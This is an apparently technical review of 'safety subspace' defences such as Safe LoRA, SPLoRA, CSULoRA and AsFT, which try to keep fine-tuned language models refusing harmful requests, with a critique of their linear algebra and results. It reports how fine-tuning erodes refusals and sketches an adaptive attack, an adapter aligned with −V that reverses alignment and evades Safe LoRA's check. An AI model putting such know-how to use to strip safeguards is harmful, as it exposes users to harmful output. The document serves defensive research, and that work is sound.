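# Constructing safety subspaces from weight differences, gradients or activations

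## Fine-tuning, low-rank adapters and the idea of a protected subspace

A safety subspace is a set of directions in a large language model's weight matrices that researchers believe are responsible for the model's safety behaviour, chiefly its refusal of harmful requests. The term comes from work on fine-tuning, which is the further training of a model on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Fine-tuning often weakens refusals as a side effect, even when the dataset contains nothing harmful. Some defences compute a safety subspace and use it to restrict how fine-tuning changes the weights.

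Developers of open-weight models often publish two checkpoints, or saved copies of the weights. The first is the base model, which has been pretrained and can continue a text but has had no instruction or safety training. The developers then train it further, on example answers and human preferences between answers, to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The result is the aligned model, which usually has "chat" or "instruct" in its name. Someone who fine-tunes the aligned model on, say, customer-service transcripts normally wants it to learn the new skill and still refuse harmful requests.

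### Low-rank adapters

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices. Each matrix W turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx, and full fine-tuning can change every entry of W. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes W and trains an added matrix ΔW, so that the layer computes (W + ΔW)x. This requires fewer trainable parameters because ΔW is the product of two thin matrices, BA. If W is m by n, then B is m by r and A is r by n, where the rank r is small, typically between 8 and 32 in the experiments below. For a W of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the method cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 and the memory requirement by a factor of 3.

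Training normally starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so ΔW is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as it did before. After training, the user can add ΔW to W, and the adapted model then runs no slower than the original.

The two factors also limit the update, because BA can add only combinations of the r columns of B to the layer's output and responds to the input only through the r rows of A. This suits defences that work with subspaces. The whole change to a layer is the product of two small matrices, and a defence can build its restriction into either one without enlarging the adapter.

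### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, then gave them 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 used the policy and a rubric to rate each answer from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful. The harmfulness score is the average rating, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers rated 5. Both measures are useful because a low average can hide very harmful answers. In one run, the score was only 1.79, but the rate was 16.1 percent.

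Fine-tuning on ten openly harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8 to 88.8 percent. A single pass over Alpaca, an ordinary instruction-following dataset, also raised the rate, from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama-2. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally led to larger increases. Mixing safety examples into the Alpaca data only partly prevented the increase. With 1,000 of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was still 22.1 percent, about four times its starting value and no better than with 250.

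Newer models show the same weakness. Guo, Chen and colleagues (*When Safety Routing Breaks*, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on either 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples. They measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests the model answers instead of refusing, and tracked general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25 percent. The figures below are percentages averaged over two random seeds.

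| Model and training | ASR before | ASR, 100 examples | ASR, 5,000 examples | MMLU before | MMLU, 100 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, full fine-tuning | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama-3.1, LoRA | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5, full fine-tuning | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 74.3 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5, LoRA | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 74.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |

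The large jumps under full fine-tuning reflect damage to much more than refusals. Llama lost almost 14 points of MMLU after 100 examples and scored close to chance after 5,000. The LoRA run on 5,000 examples is better evidence of a specific loss of safety, because Llama kept nearly all of its general knowledge but answered 44.8 percent of the harmful requests. Qwen barely changed under the same training, so how much an adapter weakens safety depends heavily on the model.

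The loss of safety also depends on the task. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school mathematics for five epochs (passes over the data), and the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 1.5 to 7.6 percent. Training on database queries raised it to 28.5 percent after five epochs and 45.0 percent after twenty. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also found that LoRA training on mathematics problems substantially reduced safety in two models, though less than harmful data did.

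Guo and colleagues report an attack success rate (ASR) of 6.2 percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before fine-tuning, while Zhang and colleagues report 1.5 percent. Both used prompts from HEx-PHI, the benchmark that Qi and colleagues created. One likely reason for the difference is that they used different judges. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini whether each answer was unsafe, while Zhang and colleagues used a classifier from another benchmark, HarmBench. Other papers search the answer for stock phrases of refusal and count an attack as successful if they find none. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), phrase matching and the classifier Llama-Guard disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 answers to harmful prompts. In 8,917 of those cases, the answer contained no refusal phrase but Llama-Guard rated it safe. Phrase matching would therefore give an ASR about nine percentage points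 higher than Llama-Guard on the same answers. This makes it safer to compare ASRs within one paper than between papers.

Researchers have not settled why harmless data does this. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several proposals, including that fine-tuning data which resembles the alignment data overrides it, and that aligned models occupy a "safe basin" of weights which further training leaves. Another proposal is that the damage comes from a minority of examples whose gradients (the directions in which training on them pushes the weights) conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues tested this by training on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. ASR on Llama still rose to 52.7 percent, against 76.2 percent for a random hundred, so conflict worsens the loss of safety but is not necessary for it. They also found that after training on 100 harmless examples,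 ten safety examples brought ASR back to zero. Needing so few suggests that the model still recognises harmful requests but has lost the link from recognition to refusal. If so, the damage might be confined to a few directions in the weights, and a defence could try to find them in advance.

### Subspaces and projectors

Four notions from linear algebra recur in nearly every such defence.

- The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix M as UΣVᵀ. It pairs input directions (the columns of V) with output directions (the columns of U) and gives each pair a strength, its singular value. The pairs with the largest singular values are the ones through which M does most of its work.
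- The column space of M is the set of all outputs that M can produce. The columns of U with non-zero singular values span it.
- An orthogonal projector splits a vector into the part inside a subspace and the part perpendicular to it. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the projector is P = UUᵀ. Px is the part inside, and (I − P)x is the remainder, where I is the identity matrix.
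- The Frobenius norm measures the size of a matrix: the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing the squared norm of PΔW by that of ΔW gives the share of an update that lies inside the subspace.

The idea of protecting a subspace during training comes from continual learning, where a network learns tasks one after another and tends to forget the earlier ones. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) computed the subspaces that mattered for an image classifier's past tasks and restricted updates for new tasks to directions orthogonal to them. This reduced forgetting, but *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) notes that the method leaves less room for learning each new task and struggles or fails when the inputs of different tasks overlap substantially. The overlap problem also applies to safety. A request for a phishing email and a request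 for a sales email share most of their words, so directions that matter for refusing the first may well matter for answering the second.

### Onto the subspace or off it

Papers use the phrase "safety subspace" for two opposite operations. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) projects the weight update ΔW onto its subspace in the layers it corrects, keeping the part that lies inside and discarding the rest. *SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) instead removes the part of the update that lies inside its own subspace and keeps the remainder.

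Projecting a fine-tuning update onto the subspace makes sense if the subspace contains the directions in which the model can move without leaving the region that alignment training reached. Projecting the update off the subspace makes sense if the subspace stores the safety behaviour, which fine-tuning must leave alone. Both readings are plausible for directions described only as "related to safety", so Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, under the names "parallel" and "orthogonal".

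Projection also keeps or removes an update and its negative equally, which matters more for projection onto the subspace. Let V be the aligned weights minus the base weights. Adding −V to the aligned weights gives back the base weights, so this update would undo the alignment training. Projection onto the column space of V leaves −V unchanged, because −V lies in that space. Projection off the space would remove −V, but it would also remove any update in the space that strengthened refusals.

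A defence can also shrink parts of an update instead of removing them with a full projection. *CSULoRA* (2026) keeps the part that aligns with its subspace and gradually shrinks the rest.

### Output side or input side

Multiplying ΔW by a projector P on the left (PΔW) restricts how the update can change the layer's output, while multiplying on the right (ΔWP) restricts which inputs the update responds to.

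Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, an update ΔW with rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and a protected direction (1, 0). The projector P onto that direction has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). The two sides and the two operations give four different results:

| | Output side (P on the left) | Input side (P on the right) |
|---|---|---|
| Projection onto the direction | rows (1, 2) and (0, 0) | rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) |
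| Projection off the direction | rows (0, 0) and (0, 1) | rows (0, 2) and (0, 1) |

The bottom row shows the two ways of protecting the direction. For an input (a, b), the original update adds (a + 2b, b) to the layer's output.

After removal on the input side, the update adds (2b, b) to the output. This no longer depends on a, so fine-tuning doesn't change the layer's output for an input along (1, 0). For other inputs, the update can still change both coordinates of the output.

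After removal on the output side, the update adds (0, b). The first output coordinate therefore stays the same for every input, harmful or harmless, and only the second can change. The output for the input (1, 0) is also unchanged, but only because ΔW has a zero in its lower left corner. If that entry were 3, the same operation would leave rows (0, 0) and (3, 1), and the update would shift the second output coordinate by 3 for the input (1, 0).

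The amount removed also differs. The squared Frobenius norm of ΔW is 6. Removing the direction (1, 0) on the input side takes away 1 of that, while removing it on the output side takes away 5. Saying that an update "overlaps" with a safety subspace therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the subspace is on the input or output side.

Input-side removal suits a defender who can list the inputs to protect. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) confines the adapter to the null space of a set of harmful prompts, so that the update has no effect on the input vectors those prompts produce at the layer. Output-side removal needs no such list when applied, but it also restricts what the layer can learn to output for harmless tasks.

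### Where the directions come from

Researchers obtain the directions from three sources, which need different materials.

- **Weight differences.** Subtracting the base weights from the aligned weights, layer by layer, gives the change that alignment training made, and its column space or leading singular directions serve as the subspace. This takes both checkpoints and no prompts.
- **Gradients.** The gradient of the loss on safe responses to harmful prompts shows which weight changes would most affect refusals, and the dominant directions of such gradients form the subspace. This takes the aligned model and a set of harmful prompts with safe answers.
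- **Activations.** Running the aligned model on harmful prompts, sometimes with harmless ones for contrast, yields hidden states (the vectors that pass between layers), and the subspace consists of the directions that these states occupy or that separate the two kinds of prompt. This takes the aligned model and the prompts, and some methods also use safe answers.

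## The difference between aligned and base weights

Safe LoRA (Hsu et al.) computes a safety subspace from the weights alone. It corrects a LoRA adapter after fine-tuning, without further training, and can use a substitute if no base checkpoint is available. The method has four steps for each weight matrix that the adapter changes.

1. Compute the weight difference V, the aligned weights minus the base weights.
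2. Build a matrix from V that projects onto its column space. The exact version is Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. Computing the inverse is slow, so Safe LoRA normally uses a substitute, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖_F, where ‖V‖_F is the Frobenius norm of V.
3. Multiply the update ΔW by C from the left, and compute the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW. A score of 1 means that the two matrices point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are perpendicular.
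4. If the score is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise leave ΔW alone.

The user can also fix a number K and project the K layers with the lowest scores. Projection only replaces B with CB, so the adapter stays the same size. On an H100 GPU, computing C took 0.0086 seconds and computing Ĉ took 2.17 seconds, about 250 times as long.

Hsu and colleagues assume that the difference between the aligned and base weights isolates something related to safety. They read a low score as a sign that fine-tuning has moved away from what alignment training did, and they hypothesise that this departure causes the loss of safety. They project only some layers because the fine-tuning update also carries the skill the user wanted.

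### When the exact projector does nothing

The formula for Ĉ is the textbook projector for a tall matrix whose columns are linearly independent. It behaves differently when V is square and invertible. The following derivation uses only the definition and does not appear in the Safe LoRA paper. For an invertible V, (VᵀV)⁻¹ equals V⁻¹(Vᵀ)⁻¹, so

Ĉ = V V⁻¹ (Vᵀ)⁻¹ Vᵀ = I.

The column space of an invertible matrix is the whole output space, so every update already lies inside it. Every layer therefore scores 1, so none falls below the threshold, and projecting a layer's update would leave it unchanged.

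This case matters because Safe LoRA adapts only the query and value matrices of the attention layers, and in Llama-2-7B both are square, 4,096 by 4,096. Training that changes every weight will normally produce an invertible V, since an exact linear dependence among its 4,096 columns would be a coincidence. In Llama-3-8B the value matrix is 1,024 by 4,096, so VᵀV has no inverse. The usual replacement, a pseudo-inverse, gives the identity again if V's rows are independent.

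Hsu and colleagues' measurements do not fit this algebra. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on PureBad, a set of 100 harmful examples, which raised its harmfulness score to 4.66 on Qi and colleagues' five-point scale. Projection with Ĉ lowered the score to 1.18. The identity would have left it at 4.66, so the matrix they computed cannot have been the identity.

Numerical error is one possible explanation. Forming VᵀV squares the ratio between V's largest and smallest singular values, and single-precision arithmetic has only about seven significant digits. If the ratio for V is above roughly 3,000, rounding errors can dominate the computed inverse. The software may instead have dropped the smallest singular values before inverting, which would have turned Ĉ into a projector onto V's stronger directions. The paper reports neither the rank of Ĉ nor its distance from the identity, either of which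 would help settle the question. Two later papers, on pruning and on penalties during training, use the same formula but do not discuss the invertible case either.

### How the fast substitute shrinks an update

The substitute C avoids this problem but is not a projector, which would multiply each direction by 0 or 1. C multiplies the i-th output singular direction of V by σᵢ²/‖V‖_F, where σᵢ is the corresponding singular value. C therefore depends on the size of V as well as its directions, and doubling V doubles C.

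For example, let V be the diagonal matrix diag(0.3, 0.4). Its Frobenius norm is 0.5, and C is diag(0.18, 0.32). If the update ΔW is the identity matrix, multiplying it by C reduces its norm from 1.414 to 0.367, about 26 percent of the original, but the cosine score is 0.96. The score measures only the change of direction, so it barely reflects the shrinking.

If P were a true orthogonal projector, the inner product of ΔW and PΔW would equal ‖PΔW‖², so the cosine score would reduce to ‖PΔW‖/‖ΔW‖, the fraction of the norm that remains after projection. A threshold of 0.35 would then mean that Safe LoRA projects a layer when less than about 12 percent of its update's squared norm lies inside the subspace. The threshold can't be interpreted this way with C, because C is not an orthogonal projector.

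The same algebra gives a rough estimate of how much C shrinks a real model's updates. The factors σᵢ²/‖V‖_F add up to ‖V‖_F, so for an m by m matrix their average is ‖V‖_F/m. This is also the root-mean-square size of V's entries, or the typical change that alignment training made to a single weight. In the example, both numbers are 0.25. Weights in large language models are typically a few hundredths in size, and alignment training usually changes them by less than that, so the average factor is likely to be a few hundredths at most. Projection with C keeps more of an update that lies in V's strongest directions, though the factor is never larger than V's largest singular value, and it nearly deletes most other updates.

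### An update that restores the base model

The update −V restores the base model, but it scores 1 under Ĉ and almost as high under C. In the example above, C(−V) = diag(−0.054, −0.128), and the score is 0.97. Safe LoRA projects only the layers that score below the threshold, so it would leave this update at full strength.

A rank-8 adapter cannot equal −V when V has a higher rank, but it can contain the eight strongest components of −V. Each of these components alone scores exactly 1 under C, because C rescales it without changing its direction. An update with a high score therefore uses the directions that alignment training used, but it may either continue that training or reverse it.

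Ordinary harmful fine-tuning does not seem to work this way. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on between 10 and 500 harmful examples and compared the resulting updates with the weight difference. The cosine similarity averaged about 0.0006, whereas an exact reversal would give −1. The counterexample matters more for an attacker who knows the method and trains an adapter to stay within V's column space. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that such an adaptive attack might bypass Safe LoRA.

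### Results on Llama-2

The main experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat with rank-8 LoRA on 64 matrices, two in each of 32 blocks. Before fine-tuning, the model had a harmfulness score of 1.058 and an attack success rate (ASR) of 3.03 percent. The table shows the results after fine-tuning on PureBad, on about 50,000 Alpaca examples, and on a mix of 1,000 dialogues with summaries and the 100 PureBad examples.

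| Training data | Harmfulness, LoRA | Harmfulness, Safe LoRA | ASR, LoRA (%) | ASR, Safe LoRA (%) | Usefulness, LoRA | Usefulness, Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PureBad | 4.66 | 1.055 | 95.76 | 3.03 | 4.54 | 6.34 |
| Alpaca | 2.25 | 1.09 | 86.67 | 6.67 | 5.06 | 5.62 |
| Dialog Summary with PureBad | 2.63 | 1.297 | 45.45 | 8.79 | 50.66% | 49.79% |

Usefulness in the first two rows is the MT-Bench score, for which GPT-4 rates answers to general questions from 1 to 10. In the third row, it is ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap between the model's summary and a reference summary. The original model scored 6.31 on MT-Bench and 34 percent on ROUGE-1.

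The ASR of 86.67 percent after Alpaca overstates the damage, because Hsu and colleagues measured it by matching refusal phrases. If GPT-4 had rated every answer without such a phrase 3 or higher for harmfulness, the average would have been at least 2.73. It was 2.25, so GPT-4 must have rated many of these answers 1 or 2. The fall in harmfulness from 2.25 to 1.09 is the more reliable sign of improvement. Two defences that mix extra safety examples into the training data kept harmfulness below 1.21 on PureBad but did much worse on Alpaca, scoring 2.04 and 2.56. Hsu and colleagues suggest that a dataset as large as Alpaca would need more safety examples than they added.

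Dialog Summary is the most realistic of the three tests, because the user gains a skill that the original model lacked. A threshold of 0.35 selected 7 of the 64 matrices, and projecting them removed most of the added harmfulness but lowered ROUGE-1 by less than one point. Safe LoRA also helped when the dialogues contained no harmful examples, reducing the harmfulness score from 1.27 with plain LoRA to 1.061 while ROUGE-1 stayed at about 50 percent.

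Larger shares of harmful data required more projection. With 30 percent harmful data, Hsu and colleagues projected 18 matrices, and harmfulness fell from 3.460 to 1.233. With 50 percent, they projected 34, and harmfulness fell from 3.915 to 1.312. ROUGE-1 stayed between 48 and 50 percent in both cases. They do not explain how they chose how many matrices to project, and a defender would not normally know the share of harmful data in advance.

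The method was less effective on other models. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, about 35 percent of the layers had to be projected, and harmfulness fell from 1.65 to 1.268 on the mixed dialogue data. On Gemma, harmfulness fell from 3.803 to 2.209, but the ASR was still 32.42 percent.

### Whether projection erases the update

In the PureBad experiment, Hsu and colleagues projected all 64 matrices. The resulting model scored almost the same as the original on every measure: 1.055 against 1.058 for harmfulness, 6.34 against 6.31 on MT-Bench, and 3.03 percent ASR for both. Deleting the adapter would have restored the original model exactly. Deletion is a good outcome here because PureBad contains nothing a well-meaning user would want the model to learn, but the result is no evidence that C can separate the harmful part of an update from the useful part.

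Llama-3-8B-Instruct is a better test, because fine-tuning on PureBad raised its MT-Bench score from 5.18 to 5.85. Safe LoRA brought harmfulness back to 1.10, close to the original 1.097, but it also lowered MT-Bench to 5.05, erasing the gain. Llama-2, after full fine-tuning on PureBad followed by projection, also ended up close to the original model, with a harmfulness score of 1.05, an ASR of 3.03 percent and an MT-Bench score of 6.40.

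The Alpaca results are harder to interpret because the paper reports two sets. In the main comparison, Safe LoRA has a harmfulness score of 1.09 and an MT-Bench score of 5.62, while in the comparison of C with Ĉ, C scores 1.05 and 6.35 on the same data. The second pair of scores is again very close to the original model's. The gap may arise because the runs projected different numbers of layers, but the paper does not state this.

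Hsu and colleagues justify projecting every matrix of the model trained on PureBad with a similarity measure based on 1/(1 + ‖CΔW − ΔW‖). The measure was 0.45 for PureBad, 0.73 for the mixed dialogue data and 0.80 for Alpaca, and they conclude that PureBad trained the model in an unsafe direction. But the measure also falls as an update gets larger. If C removes nearly all of ΔW, then ‖CΔW − ΔW‖ is close to ‖ΔW‖, so the low value for PureBad may only show that its update was larger.

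The Dialog Summary results show that Safe LoRA did not erase that adapter as a whole, but not whether the seven projected matrices kept anything useful. The other 57 matrices kept their full updates, which could have been enough for summarising on their own. Setting the seven updates to zero and comparing the result with projection would test this.

### Removing layers instead of projecting them

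*Safe Pruning LoRA* (Ao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison. Its method, SPLoRA, computes the projection of each LoRA update with the exact formula and measures the Frobenius distance between the update and its projection. It then deletes the adapters from the ten layers with the largest distances. A variant, SRLoRA, selects layers the same way but replaces their updates with the projections.

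The table gives results for fine-tuning on dialogue summaries with PureBad mixed in.

| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat, ASR (%) | Llama-2-7B-Chat, ROUGE-1 (%) | Gemma-7B-it, ASR (%) | Gemma-7B-it, ROUGE-1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 5.22 | 21.85 | 9.26 | 23.58 |
| LoRA | 25.32 | 31.04 | 70.46 | 32.61 |
| Safe LoRA | 8.57 | 29.15 | 33.56 | 33.70 |
| SRLoRA (replaces layers with projections) | 6.73 | 31.12 | 29.65 | 33.34 |
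| SPLoRA (deletes layers) | 6.92 | 30.86 | 25.64 | 34.32 |

On Llama-2, deleting the selected updates worked about as well as projecting them, and on Gemma it worked slightly better. This would be expected if projection removed most of the update, and it also suggests that much of the benefit comes from choosing which layers to correct. For an invertible V, the exact projector on Llama-2 would again be the identity, so all the distances would be zero and SRLoRA would have left the ASR at 25.32 percent. The computed matrix must therefore have differed from the one the formula gives here too.

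Ao and colleagues attribute SPLoRA's advantage over Safe LoRA to their distance measure, E-DIEM. It takes each layer's Frobenius distance, subtracts the average over all layers, and divides by the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the distances. If these constants are the same for every layer, as the definitions suggest, rescaling does not change the order of the layers, and the ten layers with the highest E-DIEM scores are those with the largest Frobenius distances. The main difference from Safe LoRA's cosine score is then that a distance depends on the size of the update. In Ao and colleagues' tests, the cosine score selected mainly the first and last blocks of the network, while the distance selected blocks throughout it.

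Deleting more layers did not steadily improve safety. The ASR on Llama-2 was 7.93 percent with five layers deleted, 6.92 with ten, 7.56 with fifteen and 8.62 with twenty, although deleting the whole adapter would have restored it to 5.22. Differences of one or two points between methods are therefore weak evidence. Another table, for Alpaca without harmful examples, lists a harmfulness score of 0.79 for SPLoRA on a scale that starts at 1, so at least that entry is wrong.

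### Keeping only the strongest directions

A standard way to fix the exact projector is to keep only the k output directions of V with the largest singular values. If these directions are the columns of U_k, the projector is P_k = U_kU_kᵀ. P_k is a true projector whatever the shape of V, and it no longer depends on V's overall scale.

The choice of k determines how much the projector restricts updates. One common rule takes the smallest k whose squared singular values make up a given share of the total, often called the energy. For V = diag(0.3, 0.4), the stronger direction has 64 percent of the energy. Keeping only that direction gives P₁ = diag(0, 1), which retains half the squared norm of the identity update. A 95 percent threshold would keep both directions, making the projector the identity. In a large matrix with nearly equal singular values, the same threshold keeps about 95 percent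 of the directions, so the projector is again close to the identity. Truncation is therefore useful only if alignment training concentrated its changes in relatively few directions. It also does not deal with −V, because the strongest components of −V lie inside the truncated subspace.

The method in *CSULoRA* uses the 95 percent rule on both sides of the update. It builds an output projector P_L from V's dominant column directions and an input projector P_R from its dominant row directions. Together they split ΔW into four parts:

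- P_LΔWP_R lies inside both subspaces.
- P_LΔW(I − P_R) lies inside the output subspace only.
- (I − P_L)ΔWP_R lies inside the input subspace only.
- (I − P_L)ΔW(I − P_R) lies outside both.

The method keeps the first part unchanged and multiplies each of the others by a factor γ = 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the squared norm of that part divided by the sum of the squared norm of the first part and 5 percent of the squared norm of the whole update. Parts that are large compared with the first part shrink the most. These factors solve an optimisation problem that balances staying close to the original update against reducing what lies outside the subspaces, so the method needs no further training and no threshold. The result can have a higher rank than the original adapter, so a final singular value decomposition finds the closest matrix of the original rank.

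Suppose that the part inside both subspaces has 1 percent of an update's squared norm, the two parts inside only one subspace have 9 percent each, and the part outside both has 81 percent. The reference value is 1 + 5 = 6 percent. The two middle parts then have λ = 1.5 and keep 40 percent of their size, while the part outside both has λ = 13.5 and keeps about 7 percent. Before the final rank reduction, the corrected update has about 21 percent of its original norm. "Soft" attenuation can therefore be severe, though λ cannot exceed 20, so every part keeps at least 1/21 of its size.

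*CSULoRA* tested the method on a mix of 19,000 examples of following precise instructions and 1,000 unsafe examples. It measured usefulness with IFEval, a benchmark of such instructions, and attack success rate (ASR) by searching for refusal phrases.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, IFEval (%) | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ASR (%) | Gemma-3-4B-it, IFEval (%) | Gemma-3-4B-it, ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
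| Before fine-tuning | 73.57 | 2.69 | 76.50 | 2.50 |
| LoRA | 82.96 | 60.58 | 84.42 | 48.85 |
| Safe LoRA | 80.89 | 62.12 | 85.06 | 4.04 |
| SPLoRA | 81.21 | 52.31 | 86.77 | 50.19 |
| CSULoRA | 79.20 | 1.73 | 85.78 | 1.35 |

These results are better evidence than the PureBad results that a correction can remove harm without removing the whole update. On Llama, CSULoRA kept about 60 percent of the gain in IFEval while the ASR fell below its starting value. On Gemma, it kept the entire gain. However, the experiment does not show that the directions of V are responsible, because it did not include an adapter shrunk by the same amount in all directions. Safety might be more sensitive than instruction-following to the size of an update. Each model also had only one training run.

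With a threshold of 0.5, the default in its released code, Safe LoRA failed on Llama but worked well on Gemma. A threshold of 0.35, which worked for Llama-2 on dialogue summaries, selected very few layers and gave almost the same results as plain LoRA. A threshold that works for one model may therefore not work for another, which is expected because the score depends on the singular values of each model's V.

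### The weight difference as an anchor during training

Safe LoRA, SPLoRA and CSULoRA all correct an adapter after training. AsFT, by Yang and colleagues, uses the weight difference V during training instead. It treats V as an "alignment direction" and builds a projector Ĉ from it with the same formula as Safe LoRA. It then adds a penalty to the training loss, a constant λ times the norm of (I − Ĉ)ΔW, which is the part of the update outside the projection. Yang and colleagues argue that correcting only some layers after training can disrupt features that depend on several layers, while a continuous penalty lets the layers adjust together.

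In their experiments, AsFT was safer and more accurate than Safe LoRA on average. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to classify news articles, with between 0 and 20 percent harmful examples in the data. On average, 21.52 percent of answers were unsafe after ordinary fine-tuning, 6.76 percent with Safe LoRA and 4.08 percent with AsFT. Accuracy was 83.26, 80.98 and 83.78 percent, in the same order. On school mathematics with 10 percent harmful data, 56.0 percent of answers were unsafe after ordinary fine-tuning, 36.0 percent with Safe LoRA and 14.4 percent with AsFT.

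The algebra makes it hard to attribute this improvement to the alignment direction. If V is a square, invertible matrix, Ĉ is the identity and the penalty is always zero. If V is instead one long vector of all the weight changes, Ĉ projects onto a single line. A harmful update has a cosine similarity of about 0.0006 with that line, so less than one millionth of its squared norm lies along it. The penalty then applies to almost the entire update, which is nearly the same as penalizing any move away from the aligned weights. Using C in place of Ĉ would have a similar effect wherever C is small.

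An ablation in the same paper penalised the part of the update along V instead. The share of unsafe answers stayed high however large the penalty was. Yang and colleagues take this as support for the alignment direction, but the same result would be expected if almost none of the update lies along V. They did not test a penalty on the norm of ΔW alone, which would distinguish the two explanations. Their closest comparison was Lisa, a method that limits how far training drifts, which left 14.48 percent of answers unsafe in the news experiment. That counts somewhat against the simpler explanation, though Lisa also differs from AsFT in other ways.

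As geometric evidence, they report that a model stays safe under much larger changes along V than along the direction of a harmful update. The largest safe change was longer along V by a factor of 13 for Llama-2, about 44 for Qwen-2 and about 67 for Gemma-2. They call the safe region, which extends along V, a "narrow safety basin" and treat everything perpendicular to V as potentially harmful. They also report that harmful updates had a lower cosine similarity with V than random directions did (0.0006 against 0.0085).

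The comparison with random directions is doubtful. The typical cosine between V and an independent, zero-mean random direction in N dimensions is about 1/√N, which is 0.00024 for a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and less for the whole model. The reported value for random directions is about 35 times too large, and the harmful updates are, if anything, slightly less perpendicular to V than expected by chance. Nearly all random directions in such a large space are almost perpendicular to V, yet earlier work that Yang and colleagues cite found that models stay safe under moderate random perturbations. Being perpendicular to V therefore cannot by itself make an update harmful.

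## What the weight difference contains besides safety

The weight difference V, which Safe LoRA and its successors treat as a record of safety training, also records everything else the developers taught the model after pretraining.

1. Developers teach the aligned model several things together. It learns to follow instructions, keep track of a conversation, answer in a certain style and refuse harmful requests. It also learns a chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins.
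2. V is the sum of these changes. If the developers train in stages, V equals the weight change from the first stage plus the change from the second, and so on.
3. The column space of a sum need not match the column space of any one part. It usually contains directions from all of them, and its strongest directions may come from a part that has little to do with refusals.

The column space of V therefore need not represent only safety, though it may well include it. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) describes the change from unaligned to aligned weights as the integration of safety behaviours into the parameters, but the change could equally be described as integrating instruction-following or style. Hsu and colleagues write that V reflects both instruction tuning and safety alignment, although their argument for projection depends on treating it as safety-related.

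A small example with invented numbers shows how this mixture could mislead. Suppose that instruction tuning changes only the first coordinate of a layer, by 0.5, that refusal training changes only the second, by 0.1, and that neither changes the third, so V = diag(0.5, 0.1, 0). The full column space contains both trained directions. But the first direction has 96 percent of V's energy, so the 95 percent rule in CSULoRA would keep only the instruction-following direction. Safe LoRA's fast substitute C would multiply the instruction-following direction by 0.49 and the refusal direction by 0.02, a ratio of about 25 to 1, although the original changes differ only fivefold. The kind of training that produced each direction can't be identified from V alone.

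### Adding the difference to other models

Adding V to a model that has never had chat training is one way to find out what V contains. In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining Llama-2-13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, then added the chat vector, which is the weight difference between Llama-2-13B-Chat and its base model. GPT-4 rated the answers to 80 general questions from 0 to 10, with its own answers as the standard for a 10. The model with the chat vector scored 7.03, compared with 6.13 for a model fine-tuned on about 80,000 Chinese prompts and answers. Fine-tuning first and then adding the vector gave 7.37.

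The chat vector also transferred safer behaviour. On prompts about insults, 66.0 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers were unsafe, against 13.5 percent for the model with the chat vector. On prompts about crime, the figures were 37.5 and 8.0 percent. The model with the vector did worse on physical harm, where 5.5 percent of its answers were unsafe, against 1.5 percent for the fine-tuned model.

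The vector may also carry the ability to hold a conversation. In one example dialogue, a fine-tuned model with the chat vector recalled a phrase that the user had earlier asked it to remember, although its fine-tuning data contained only single exchanges. There is better evidence that the vector affects which language a model answers in. When Huang and colleagues added it to Chinese-LLaMA-13B, another model with continued pretraining in Chinese, the model often answered Chinese prompts in English.

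| Chinese-LLaMA-13B with | Score on general questions | Answers in Chinese on safety prompts (%) | Unsafe answers, insults (%) | Unsafe answers, crime (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat vector | 7.07 | 20.9 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Half the chat vector | 4.61 | 99.9 | 47.5 | 17.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 7.58 | 100 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
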